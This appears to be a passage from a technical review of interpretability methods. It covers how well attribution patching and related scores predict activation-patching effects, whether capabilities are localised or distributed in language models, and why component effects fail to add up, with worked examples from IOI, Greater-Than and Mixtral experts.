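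Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both scores with activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts. The table gives correlations with the patching results for some of their eight models.

| Model | Attention, attribution patching | Attention, RelP | MLPs, attribution patching | MLPs, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.006 | 0.956 |
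| Gemma2-2B | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.910 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.471 | 0.622 |

Plain attribution patching works very well on the attention heads of GPT-2 small, where the IOI circuit lies, and this may have made it look more dependable than it is. In GPT-2 large, it gives essentially no information about the MLPs. RelP fixes this, but in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, even its best correlation explains less than 40% of the variation.

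Sundararajan and colleagues show that relevance propagation can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. Their objection was about input maps, but it also applies to component scores. The effect of patching a component depends only on what function the later layers compute, so a score that depends on how they compute it can't always match that effect.

### Contributions that softmax hides

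Attention creates a separate problem for attribution because a head uses the softmax function to turn its attention scores into weights that add up to one, so lowering one score raises the other weights.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an attention head with three positions. The attention weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values are 1, 1 and 0, so the head outputs 1. Removing the first position's attention score moves its weight to the second position, which holds the same value, so the output is still 1. Removing only the second score has no effect on the output either. Removing both moves all the weight to the third position and the output falls to 0, so the head acts as an OR gate on the first two positions.

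The gradient fails for the same reason. If $s_j$ is the weight on position $j$ and $g_j$ is how much the model's output depends on that weight, the gradient with respect to the attention score $a_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k (g_j - g_k)$$

Two positions with the same content have the same $g$, so the difference between their $g$ values is zero, and positions with different content contribute little because their weights are tiny. The gradient is therefore close to zero even though the head depends on the content those two positions share. Edin and colleagues found an average of between 65 and 1,200 such cases per input, depending on the model and dataset.

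Their correction, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), leaves the forward pass unchanged but recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass, which evens out the weights. If the weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, the temperature of 2 they used raises the third to 0.066. The contrast between the third position and the other two then contributes more to the gradient, which more than triples.

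GIM also holds the normalisation divisor constant, as RelP does, and halves the gradient where two quantities that depend on the same input are multiplied. For example, the product $4x \times 5x$ is 180 at $x = 3$. Its gradient there is 120, so a linear estimate of the effect of setting $x$ to zero is 360, twice the true change.

On a public benchmark for locating circuits, where higher values mean the circuit retains more performance, GIM averaged 2.13, against 1.56 for EAP-IG, 0.93 for plain attribution patching and 0.27 for random selection. On a metric that ignores the sign of the attribution scores, GIM did only about as well as EAP-IG.

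The softmax correction may not be the main reason GIM works well. Edin and colleagues switched off GIM's changes one at a time and measured how well it found the input words that mattered. On yes/no questions with a small Llama model, it scored 0.69 with all the changes, 0.68 without the softmax correction, 0.45 without the halving, and 0.36 when they let the normalisation divisor vary.

GIM also changes what the attribution score measures. Its softmax correction estimates the effect of changing several attention scores together, so it can't be a better estimate of the effect of changing one. Edin and colleagues accept this and say the right effect to estimate depends on the causal question. They also acknowledge that GIM assumes every perturbation affects all the interacting scores, which may not be true.

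*AtP* (2024) handles saturated attention more conservatively. It recomputes the softmax exactly for each patched query or key and uses the gradient only from there on, so it still estimates the effect of a single patch. The paper also describes false negatives that arise when a component's large positive and negative effects cancel, which lets a small error in either one determine the score. It drops random parts of the backward pass so that the effects no longer cancel completely.

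### How well scores predict interventions

Syed and colleagues made an early comparison of attribution patching with activation patching, on a small model that completes Python documentation. Attribution patching explained only 27% of the variation in the activation patching scores ($R^2 = 0.27$). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.53, from which they concluded that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. The slope is weak evidence for this, because an $R^2$ of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, which would give almost the same slope between two equally spread sets of scores without any general exaggeration. They found better evidence in a handful of outlying connections, where the metric levelled off as they gradually moved the activation from clean to corrupted.

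Despite the poor match, selecting the highest-scoring connections recovered published circuits better on average than ACDC, a slower search that uses real interventions. Choosing a circuit only requires the important connections to rank high, so it can work even when individual scores have large errors. But people had found the benchmark circuits by hand, and Syed and colleagues call them imperfect. Some findings that models are modular also rely on attribution patching ("How far capabilities have been located in language models").

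In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) tested whether scores predict the effect of intervening on several heads at once. They gave Pythia-410M prompts containing 200 symbols, each B or C, and measured its preference between two unrelated answer words, neither of which was correct. The effect to be located was the change in preference when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150.

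They scored each head by direct logit attribution, using the change in its output's projection onto the answer difference from one condition to the other. They scored a set of heads by adding its heads' scores. They then intervened on the whole set at the last token, either zeroing the heads' outputs or replacing them with their averages from the other condition. They tested 500 sets in each of four orderings of the symbols.

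| Intervention on the set | Correlation with the summed scores |
|---|---|
| Ablation | 0.841 to 0.923 |
| Mean patching | 0.755 to 0.884 |

These are strong correlations for such a simple score, but the setting favors it because all the interventions are at the last token. A head there can affect the answer directly, so indirect effects probably matter less than they would earlier in the prompt. Li and colleagues also prove that the summed score is close to the intervention's effect whenever the leftover nonlinear part is small. They note that the model's additive design doesn't guarantee this condition, and that a correlation doesn't bound the error for any particular set.

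The paper's procedure uses the scores only to select the top half of the model's 384 heads. It then narrows these to 48 by intervening on one head at a time, and builds a set of at most 12 by testing heads together. Ablating the final sets removed 65.5% to 91.6% of the count effect, while ablating random sets of the same size from the same layers removed 2% to 7%.

Eight heads chosen using symbolic prompts with the answers "yes" and "no" also mattered in an ordinary-language task, which was to read 16 short reports and judge which of two states had more support. Ablating these heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for matched random sets. Li and colleagues say they can't tell whether the heads weigh evidence or just help to write "yes" or "no". The second explanation is hard to dismiss because, when the answers were "cat" and "dog", heads chosen for a different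 pair of answer words removed only 38% of the effect, while heads chosen for "cat" and "dog" removed 64%. Scores can therefore predict the effects of interventions well without establishing what the chosen heads do.

### Plausible findings in random networks

Any set of attribution scores can be ranked, so even a network with random weights has ten highest-scoring heads. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it made thousands of comparisons without correcting for their number.

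The paper collects similar results for neural networks. Maps over input pixels can still look sensible after someone randomises the network's weights, and searches for circuits have returned explanations of random networks. Its remedy is to run the same analysis on $B$ randomised versions of the network and count how many do at least as well as the real one:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{randomised networks scoring at least as high}\}}{B + 1}$$

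Twenty randomised networks are enough to reach a value below 0.05.

The paper tests this on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than chance, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the same layer in 100 randomly initialised copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random copies. Much of the information was already in the words, and random layers preserved it.

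These experiments test whether a layer holds information, so they don't show that ablation or attribution patching fails in the same way. A random network can't do IOI, so an ablation would have no performance to remove. A more useful control for a localisation claim keeps the trained model and randomises something else. The paper suggests reinitialising a single block, rotating the activations at random, shuffling the labels or using a partly trained checkpoint. It also recommends reporting how much a result varies across datasets, random seeds and choices of intervention.

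Li and colleagues' matched random heads are a control of this kind. For one ordering of the symbols, they also repeated their whole selection procedure 99 times with shuffled condition labels. The real result gave $p = 0.01$, the smallest value possible with 99 trials. This is good evidence that the selected heads matter more than heads chosen by the same search from noise, but it doesn't rule out that another set of heads would work too.

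A significance test can't fill that gap, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows with an OR gate like the one in the toy network. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the behaviour perfectly when everything outside them is off. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A and B are interchangeable. A further intervention is needed to separate the candidates. Switching A on when the input would leave it off turns on the real network's output, and the circuit {B} can't reproduce that. The paper concludes that a component's effect is a well-defined quantity, but that a large effect doesn't establish that the mechanism is in that component.

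## What it means for a capability to be distributed

When researchers call a capability distributed, they may mean that it is spread over many components that each contribute a little, that it shares components with other capabilities, or that it is redundant, meaning that any of several components could support it alone. These properties often occur together, but each interferes with localisation differently.

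### Spread, shared and redundant

Suppose a model has a logit difference of 3.5 on some task, and 100 heads each contribute 0.035 of it. The capability is spread across the heads, so removing any one of them lowers the logit difference by 1%, which is easy to mistake for noise. A researcher who takes a small effect as a sign of absence (premise 4) would rule out all 100 heads one by one, although together they produce the entire logit difference.

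Sharing casts doubt on premise 3, that a large effect shows where a capability is located. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Removing the neuron could damage both answers, but it would be odd to call it the location of either cybersecurity or Bible knowledge.

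Premise 4 fails for the OR network because the network is redundant. Premise 2 also fails, because removing both A and B destroys the behaviour, and that loss is attributable to the pair rather than to either component.

Removing several components together helps distinguish a spread capability from a redundant one. If the 100 heads' contributions simply add, removing 50 of them halves the logit difference to 1.75, whereas removing one component of a redundant pair leaves it unchanged. This only works with a graded metric, because accuracy can make a spread capability look redundant. If an answer counts as correct whenever the logit difference is above zero, accuracy on this prompt stays at 100% until the last head is removed.

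### An index of distribution

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, propose a single number for how distributed a computation is. They remove components in many random combinations and average the difference that each one makes, which gives its Shapley value (see "Why effects measured one at a time do not add up"). If $c_i$ is this average contribution for component $i$ out of $N$, their index of distributed computation is

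$$D = -\frac{1}{\log N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \log p_i \qquad \text{where} \quad p_i = \frac{c_i^2}{\sum_j c_j^2}$$

$D$ is 0 when only one component contributes and 1 when all the contributions are the same size. If two of four components contribute equally and the others contribute nothing, $D$ is 0.5.

Squaring the contributions discards their signs, so $D$ is 1 both for four components that contribute 0.25 each and for four that contribute 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, even though the last of these lowers performance. $D$ also can't distinguish spread from redundancy, since A and B get equal credit in both the AND network and the OR network, which gives the two networks the same $D$. $D$ is best read as a measure of how evenly the credit is divided.

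Dixit and colleagues first studied small networks that classify handwritten digits, with 200 neurons in a single hidden layer. They trained some with regularisation (an L1 or L2 penalty on large weights) and some without. The L1 penalty is proportional to the weights' absolute values and pushes many weights almost to zero, while the L2 penalty uses their squares. All the networks had over 90% accuracy before Dixit and colleagues set groups of neurons to zero.

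| Training | 40 most useful neurons removed | Other 160 neurons removed |
|---|---|---|
| L1 or L2 regularisation | Accuracy falls to chance | No effect |
| No regularisation | Accuracy falls to 50% | Accuracy falls slightly |

Since the two groups make up the whole hidden layer, removing one also shows what the other can do by itself. In the regularised networks, 40 neurons account for all of the accuracy and the other 160 for none of it, which is near-ideal localisation. Without regularisation, the top 40 alone are nearly as accurate as the full network, but the other 160 alone still classify half the digits correctly. The losses from removing each group add up to much less than the 80 or more percentage points between chance and normal accuracy. Either the groups partly duplicate each other, or accuracy doesn't reflect some of the damage, as in the example of the 100 heads.

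In a 100-neuron network, L1 regularisation concentrated the computation in fewer neurons but didn't make those neurons more specialised. A few hubs each contributed heavily to many digits, so the digits shared more of the computation. Without regularisation, some neurons helped with certain digits and hurt others, so the sign of their effect depended on the digit. The amount of spread also varied by digit, with $D$ highest for 9 and lowest for 1, which is little more than a straight line.

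### Experts in a large language model

Dixit and colleagues then applied the method to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with about 47 billion parameters. Each of its 32 layers contains eight experts, which are separate MLPs, and a router selects two of them for each token. Dixit and colleagues scored all 256 experts on arithmetic with large numbers, identifying languages and naming capital cities. They then removed experts based on the arithmetic scores and tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems on which the full model normally scores about 65%.

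| Experts removed | Effect on GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| The lowest-scoring expert | Rises slightly |
| The 5 lowest | Falls by 4 points |
| The 70 lowest | Falls by 14 points |
| One high-scoring expert | Falls by about as much as for the 70 lowest |
| The 40 highest | Falls to zero |

Removing the 70 lowest experts lowered performance by an average of 0.2 points per expert, so removing them one at a time would have made nearly all of them look irrelevant. Dixit and colleagues suggest that some experts are redundant, or that the router sends their work to other experts. Many small, separate contributions would produce much the same result.

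Experts with large effects on a task may not be specific to it. One expert in the second layer had an unusually large effect in all three domains, and removing it lowered average accuracy by 16 points from 87.8%. Removing the other seven experts in that layer made no significant difference. Because the model needs this expert for capital cities as well as for sums, it isn't a good candidate for the location of arithmetic. In the first six layers, the experts that mattered for one task tended to matter for all of them. In later layers, the experts' contributions were similar for tasks within a domain but much less similar across domains, so any experts specific to arithmetic are more likely to be there.

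This experiment comes closer than most to testing a capability, because scores from bare arithmetic predicted which experts mattered for word problems. But GSM8K alone can't show whether the model scored zero after losing 40 experts because it could no longer do mathematics or because it could no longer write coherent text.

### Whether the unit makes a capability look distributed

One reply is that capabilities look distributed because researchers have chosen the wrong units of analysis. A quantity that lies along a single axis in one coordinate system can have thousands of non-zero coordinates in another.

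*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of units matters. An MLP layer computes one activation per neuron, then multiplies these activations by a matrix to get the vector it writes into the residual stream. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of that vector as the units, but Arora and colleagues used the activations. They reason that a nonlinear function acts on each activation separately, which encourages meaningful quantities to line up with individual neurons, while nothing similar singles out the coordinates of the output.

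They tested subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, for example whether "The parents" should be followed by "are" or "is". They scored the units on 300 pairs of prompts, kept the highest-scoring ones, replaced the rest with their averages, and checked the result on 40 new pairs. Circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates. With RelP scores, about 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the model's logit difference, and ablating them removed nearly all of it. These circuits were about as small as those built from sparse autoencoder features. So the choice of unit can make the same computation in the same model look about 100 times more distributed.

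This is strong evidence about a narrow task. The sentences came from four templates, and the attention heads kept working while the MLP neurons were tested. Grammatical ability would need many such circuits, which together might involve a large part of the model. Arora and colleagues also traced how the model gets from a city to its state to the state's capital, and changed the answer by intervening on small sets of neurons, but that result also concerns a specific chain of facts.

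*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) compares neurons with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, in the older image classifier AlexNet. The principal components gave explanations that were more complete and easier to understand.

### What a readable neuron locates

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata argues that the standard view of neurons is mostly wrong. According to that view, which has been standard for several years, a typical neuron takes part in several unrelated features because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped develop the standard view.

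Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two "poles". An MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, so a negative activation adds a vector in the opposite direction and can do a different job. The "John" neuron, for instance, adds "John" when its activation is negative. In Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Ordinary ablation removes both poles at once, so a neuron's average effect on a task can combine the effects of two jobs, possibly with opposite signs.

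Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on how much weight weak activations get and on what counts as one thing. His 2023 project at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), his new figure for a random sample of 500 neurons in that model is about 70%. Comparing 1.7% with 70% is fairer than comparing it with 90%, because both figures are for the same model, and the increase is still very large.

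*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) points out that researchers use several criteria for whether a unit has a single meaning. The unit might, for example, fire on a coherent set of inputs, have a short description, or play one causal role, and it can meet one criterion but not another. The causal role is the most relevant to localisation. Shone and Dunlap come closer to testing it because they look at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

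This result is compatible with extensive sharing. The "John" neuron adds only one concept, but two unrelated facts use it. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. They describe several interpretable paths to the same fact, which sounds like redundancy. Even a single fact can therefore be distributed while every neuron involved is interpretable, and a capability that draws on thousands of facts is probably at least as distributed.

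The Register's *DeepMind boffins brain-damage AI to find out what makes it tick* (2018) describes an earlier experiment on image classifiers, in which DeepMind researchers deleted neurons that responded to a single class, such as cats, and performance changed little. In the Hindustan Times article, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, raises a related objection to Cammarata's essay. He worries that a neuron with a clear meaning could still do something unforeseen in combination with others. If so, even a complete dictionary of neurons would not show which combinations produce a given capability.

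*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that ablating the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on each forward pass of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. But the surviving neurons can differ from one token to the next. If the surviving 7.8% were chosen at random for each token, 30 tokens would together use about 91% of the neurons. The real sets surely overlap more, but sparse activity on each token doesn't imply that a capability depends on only a few neurons over a whole text.

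A larger model can need a smaller share of its neurons but a greater number of them. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 models had to keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. A localisation claim has to name a small set of components, so the rising count seems more relevant than the falling share.

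### A capability as a change to many weights

Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, give up the search for responsible components and treat a capability as a pattern of weights across the whole network. They look for a small change to the weights that removes one capability and leaves the rest intact. Each weight matrix $W_0$ in the attention and MLP layers becomes

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

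where $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor, and $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices that limit the change to rank $r$. With the rank of 2 that Fu and colleagues mostly used, the change can respond to only two combinations of a layer's inputs and can write along only two directions. Training adjusts $A$ and $B$ until the model gives the right and wrong answers similar probabilities, with a penalty for altering what the layers compute on ordinary text.

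Fu and colleagues compared SCALPEL with methods that score components and then add noise to the important ones. Every method, including SCALPEL, could alter only its ten most important components. The table shows results for IOI in Llama-3.2-1B. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text.

| Method | IOI accuracy lost (points) | Perplexity (11.1 before) | Average score on 24 tasks (0.50 before) |
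|---|---|---|---|
| SCALPEL | 43 | 11.2 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching, then noise | 30 | 19.7 | 0.25 |
| Causal tracing, then noise | 38 | 104 | 0.04 |

On translation, common sense, moral reasoning and analogies, SCALPEL lowered accuracy by 20 to 28 points, and perplexity again barely changed. These tasks are closer to what people mean by a capability than choosing between "is" and "are". But each capability dataset had only 200–400 examples, with a tenth used for testing, so a 20-point drop means four to eight more wrong answers.

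The comparison also favors SCALPEL for a reason that has little to do with where capabilities are. Fu and colleagues trained SCALPEL's edits to spare other abilities, while adding random noise to a component damages everything it does. That damage is expected if capabilities share components, but it doesn't show that the scoring methods picked the wrong components.

Fu and colleagues go further and argue that capabilities occupy low-dimensional subspaces, partly because edits of rank 4 and 8 generally removed less than edits of rank 2. This inference seems mistaken, because a rank-8 edit can reproduce any rank-2 edit exactly, so the weaker results must come from the training rather than from the size of the capability. Disabling a capability may also take far fewer dimensions than implementing it. In a version of the toy network with a single "go" signal, a rank-1 edit could block that signal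 and stop every task. Fu and colleagues say that their two-dimensional subspace is not necessarily the unique or minimal one.

It is also unclear whether such edits remove anything. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. SCALPEL may have the same problem, because its training rewards the model for failing to prefer the right answer, and the model could do that while keeping the components that find the answer.

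## Why effects measured one at a time do not add up

Premise 2 requires a component's effect to belong to that component alone rather than to its combination with others. The effect would then be the same whatever state the other components are in, and the effect of removing several components would equal the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. This can fail with only two attention heads.

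### Two heads and an output of 3

Suppose heads A and B produce a logit difference of 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, and no other component matters. Either head alone may produce the 3, as in the toy network's OR version, or the network may need both, as in the AND version. Noising A leaves B clean, and denoising A leaves B corrupted.

| | Either head suffices | Both heads needed |
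|---|---|---|
| Output with both heads clean | 3 | 3 |
| Output with one head clean | 3 | 0 |
| Output with neither head clean | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of noising one head | 3 − 3 = 0 | 3 − 0 = 3 |
| Effect of denoising one head | 3 − 0 = 3 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Sum of the two noising effects | 0 | 6 |
| Effect of noising both heads | 3 | 3 |
| Cross-interaction | +3 | −3 |

Removing both heads lowers performance by 3 in each network, but the drops from removing each head alone add up to 0 in one network and 6 in the other. The cross-interaction is the joint drop minus the sum of the separate drops. Here it is positive when either head can replace the other and negative when the heads depend on each other.

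*How to use and interpret activation patching* points out that both structures can appear in real transformers. Backup heads that work in parallel resemble the network where either head is enough, while a later head that depends on an earlier one resembles the network that needs both.

### What noising measures

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, work out the general case using causal mediation analysis. This branch of statistics divides the effect of a cause into the part that passes through some intermediate variable and the part that goes around it. Here the cause is the change from the corrupted prompt $x'$ to the clean prompt $x$, and the intermediate variable is the output $M$ of one component. Let $Y(x, M(x'))$ be the logit difference when the network runs on $x$ but the component's output comes from a run on $x'$. Then the natural indirect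 effect (NIE) and the pure indirect effect (PIE) are

$$\text{NIE} = Y(x, M(x)) - Y(x, M(x'))$$

$$\text{PIE} = Y(x', M(x)) - Y(x', M(x'))$$

Noising measures the NIE, and denoising measures the PIE. Both replace the same output, but the rest of the network is processing the clean prompt in one case and the corrupted prompt in the other. Their difference is the interaction term, INT, so

$$\text{NIE} = \text{PIE} + \text{INT}$$

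Statisticians call an effect "pure" if it leaves out the interaction and "total" if it includes it, as *Extracting Mechanisms from Heterogeneous Effects* (2024) explains. In these terms, a noising effect is a total indirect effect, although researchers often treat it as the component's own contribution.

For head A, INT is the head's effect with B clean minus its effect with B corrupted. It is −3 when either head alone suffices and +3 when the network needs both. The cross-interaction subtracts in the opposite order, so its signs are reversed. In a larger network, the two can also differ in size, because INT compares a component with everything that bypasses it, while a cross-interaction concerns particular components.

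Vaidyanathan and colleagues also divide up the total effect of changing the prompt. The pure direct effect (PDE) is the effect of changing everything except the component, starting from the corrupted run:

$$\text{total effect} = \text{PIE} + \text{PDE} + \text{INT}$$

When either head suffices, this gives 3 = 3 + 3 − 3. When the network needs both heads, it gives 3 = 0 + 0 + 3, so the entire effect comes from their interaction, and assigning a share of it to A makes little sense.

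### Distance and curvature

The size of the interaction has a limit:

$$|\text{INT}| \leq \|\delta_M\| \, \|\delta_B\| \, \max \|\nabla^2 \Psi\|$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that reaches the same point in the residual stream without passing through the component. The function $\Psi$ gives the metric in terms of the residual stream at that point, and the last factor is the greatest curvature of $\Psi$ in the region between the runs. The interaction is therefore zero if either change is zero, or if the network responds linearly in that region.

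The two-head networks reach this limit. If $A$ and $B$ are the heads' outputs, each 1 when clean and 0 when corrupted, the network that needs both heads computes $3AB$, and the network that needs only one computes $3(A + B - AB)$. All the curvature comes from the product term, which is positive in the first network and negative in the second.

Curvature also caused the errors in attribution patching that Zhang and Wang studied. Those errors come from curvature along the component's own change, and a better estimate can remove them. INT comes from curvature between the component's change and the other components' changes. It is part of the true noising effect, so a perfect estimate of that effect would still contain it.

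The bound suggests remedying this by choosing prompts that produce more similar activations. Across the settings Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared, the rank correlation between NIE and PIE ranged from 0.996, where noising and denoising give almost the same ranking of components, to 0.10, where the two rankings are almost unrelated. In the IOI circuit, INT nearly disappears with symmetric token replacement, which swaps key words for others of the same kind.

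Symmetric token replacement also hides part of the circuit. It leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26 by NIE, although one of them, head 5.5, ranks second when the corrupted prompt contains three unrelated names. The induction heads contribute almost entirely through interaction, so prompts that suppress the interaction also hide the evidence for these heads.

### Two rankings of the IOI heads

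Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured NIE and PIE for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. Each corrupted prompt kept the sentence template but used three new names, none repeated. They couldn't use Wang and colleagues' mean ablation because no prompt produces an average activation, so there is no corrupted run to patch into. The table gives some of the results, with each head's rank in brackets.

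| Head | Group | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 (1) | +0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 (4) | +0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 (19) | +1.082 (2) | +1.062 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | +1.214 (1) | +1.236 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | +0.365 |

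Inserting the clean output of head 9.9 into a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, but removing the same output from a clean run lowers it by only 0.294. Between the two tests, head 9.6 falls from second place to third from last, and its effect changes sign (see "Components that lower performance").

The heads that steer the name movers show the opposite pattern, and the choice of prompts explains much of it. The corrupted prompt contains neither of the names that the metric compares. A name mover's clean output already carries "Mary", so it can raise that name's logit by itself. An S-inhibition or induction head only influences where later heads attend, and the corrupted run has no "Mary" for them to attend to. Vaidyanathan and colleagues add that the corrupted prompt has no repeated name, so the heads that detect repeats have nothing to detect.

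The PIE and NIE rankings miss different parts of the circuit. PIE ranks only one of the nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads in the top 26, while NIE ranks all nine there. But the four backup heads that most resemble name movers fall from ranks 4–12 under PIE to ranks 15–128 under NIE.

Of the circuit's 26 heads, 19 are in the top 26 by NIE and 14 are in the top 26 by PIE. Both rankings come from intervening on every head, not from gradient estimates, yet they miss 7 and 12 of the circuit's heads. Some of the missing heads have negative effects, so a ranking from most to least helpful puts them at the bottom ("How rankings and circuit metrics treat the sign of an effect").

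PIE also varies widely across prompt pairs, with a standard deviation larger than the average for 22 of the 26 heads. The averages are still precise because there are 1,000 pairs, but a head's average is a poor guide to what it does on any one prompt.

### Several components at once

For a set of components $C$, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the joint noising effect is the sum of the separate effects plus one cross-interaction for every subset of two or more:

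$$Y(\emptyset) - Y(C) = \sum_{M \in C} \text{NIE}(M) + \sum_{T \subseteq C,\; |T| \geq 2} \text{xINT}(T)$$

Here $Y(C)$ is the output after noising every component in $C$, and $Y(\emptyset)$ is the output of the clean run. For two components, the cross-interaction is

$$\text{xINT}(A, B) = Y(A) + Y(B) - Y(A, B) - Y(\emptyset)$$

Testing every pair isn't always enough. Suppose any one of three heads can produce an output of 3 on its own. Removing one or two heads leaves the output unchanged, so every pair has a cross-interaction of zero. Removing all three lowers the output by 3, and that entire effect is in the three-way term.

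In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should prefer endings above 32. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the model's early MLPs, removing MLP 1 reduced performance by 0.374 and removing MLP 2 reduced it by 0.517, which adds up to 0.891, but removing both reduced it by 1.107. The excess of 0.216, a positive cross-interaction, suggests that the two MLPs partly duplicate each other. MLP 0 had negative cross-interactions with MLPs 1, 2 and 3, as one would expect if the later MLPs use its output.

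Removing two components together can have a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. *Structure is not mechanism* (2026) ablates two rows of weights in one MLP layer of DNABERT-2, a transformer trained on DNA sequences. Removing them separately raised the model's loss by 0.0218 and 0.0064. Removing both raised it by 2.04, about 72 times the sum. A search that tested one row at a time and kept only those with large effects would have discarded both.

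### Removing the circuit and removing everything

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing all 144 heads reduces performance on the IOI task less than removing only the 26 heads in the IOI circuit. If those 26 were responsible for the task and the other 118 contributed little, both removals should reduce performance by about the same amount.

| Heads removed | Logit difference lost |
|---|---|
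| The 118 heads outside the circuit | 1.44 |
| The 26 heads in the circuit | 4.75 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

This held on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few odd prompts can't explain it. The separate effects of the two groups add up to 6.19, and their cross-interaction is −2.52.

The 118 outside heads therefore help while the circuit is intact, when removing them lowers the logit difference by 1.44, but hurt once the circuit is gone, when removing them raises it by 1.08. GPT-2 small's usual logit difference on this task is about 3.6, so losing 3.68 leaves the two names roughly equally likely, while losing 4.75 makes the wrong name more likely.

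So the rest of the network's contribution to IOI has at least two correct values, with opposite signs, depending on the state of the circuit during measurement. A figure for the heads outside the circuit is incomplete without a description of that state.

Part of this result may come from the replacement values. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) had removed connections instead of heads and similarly found that removing every connection in the model did less damage than removing the circuit, both for IOI and for Greater-Than. This happened only when they inserted activations from corrupted prompts, not when they used zero ablation. They concluded that the damage from a knockout isn't enough to judge a circuit, especially when the inserted activations come from corrupted prompts.

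That caveat limits the result to one kind of intervention, but it doesn't make the effects additive. If the outside heads help or hurt depending on both the state of the circuit and the replacement value, their effect is even less a property of those heads alone.

### Where adding works

None of this shows that effects always fail to add. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, proposes treating additivity as something to test. A researcher changes several components at once, by known amounts, and writes the result as an equation. If an intervention changes heads 2 and 5 by amounts $a_2$ and $a_5$, for example, the additive prediction is

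$$a_2 x_2 + a_5 x_5$$

where $x_2$ and $x_5$ are the unknown effects. Many such interventions give enough equations to solve for every effect. The researcher then predicts the results of combinations that played no part in the fit, and adds interaction terms only if the predictions miss in a systematic way.

Erramilli applied this to refusals in Qwen-2.5-7B. After some calibration, the additive predictions explained 98.3% of the variation in the new combinations, and adding terms for pairs of components did not detectably improve them. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the predictions needed interactions. Of the three pairs of head groups Erramilli tested, the interaction between the name movers and negative name movers improved the predictions most.

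The Qwen result is good evidence that effects measured one at a time can be enough for some behaviours, at least for the components and sizes of change in that experiment. Curvature matters more as the change gets larger, so a map that works for small changes may fail for full ablation.

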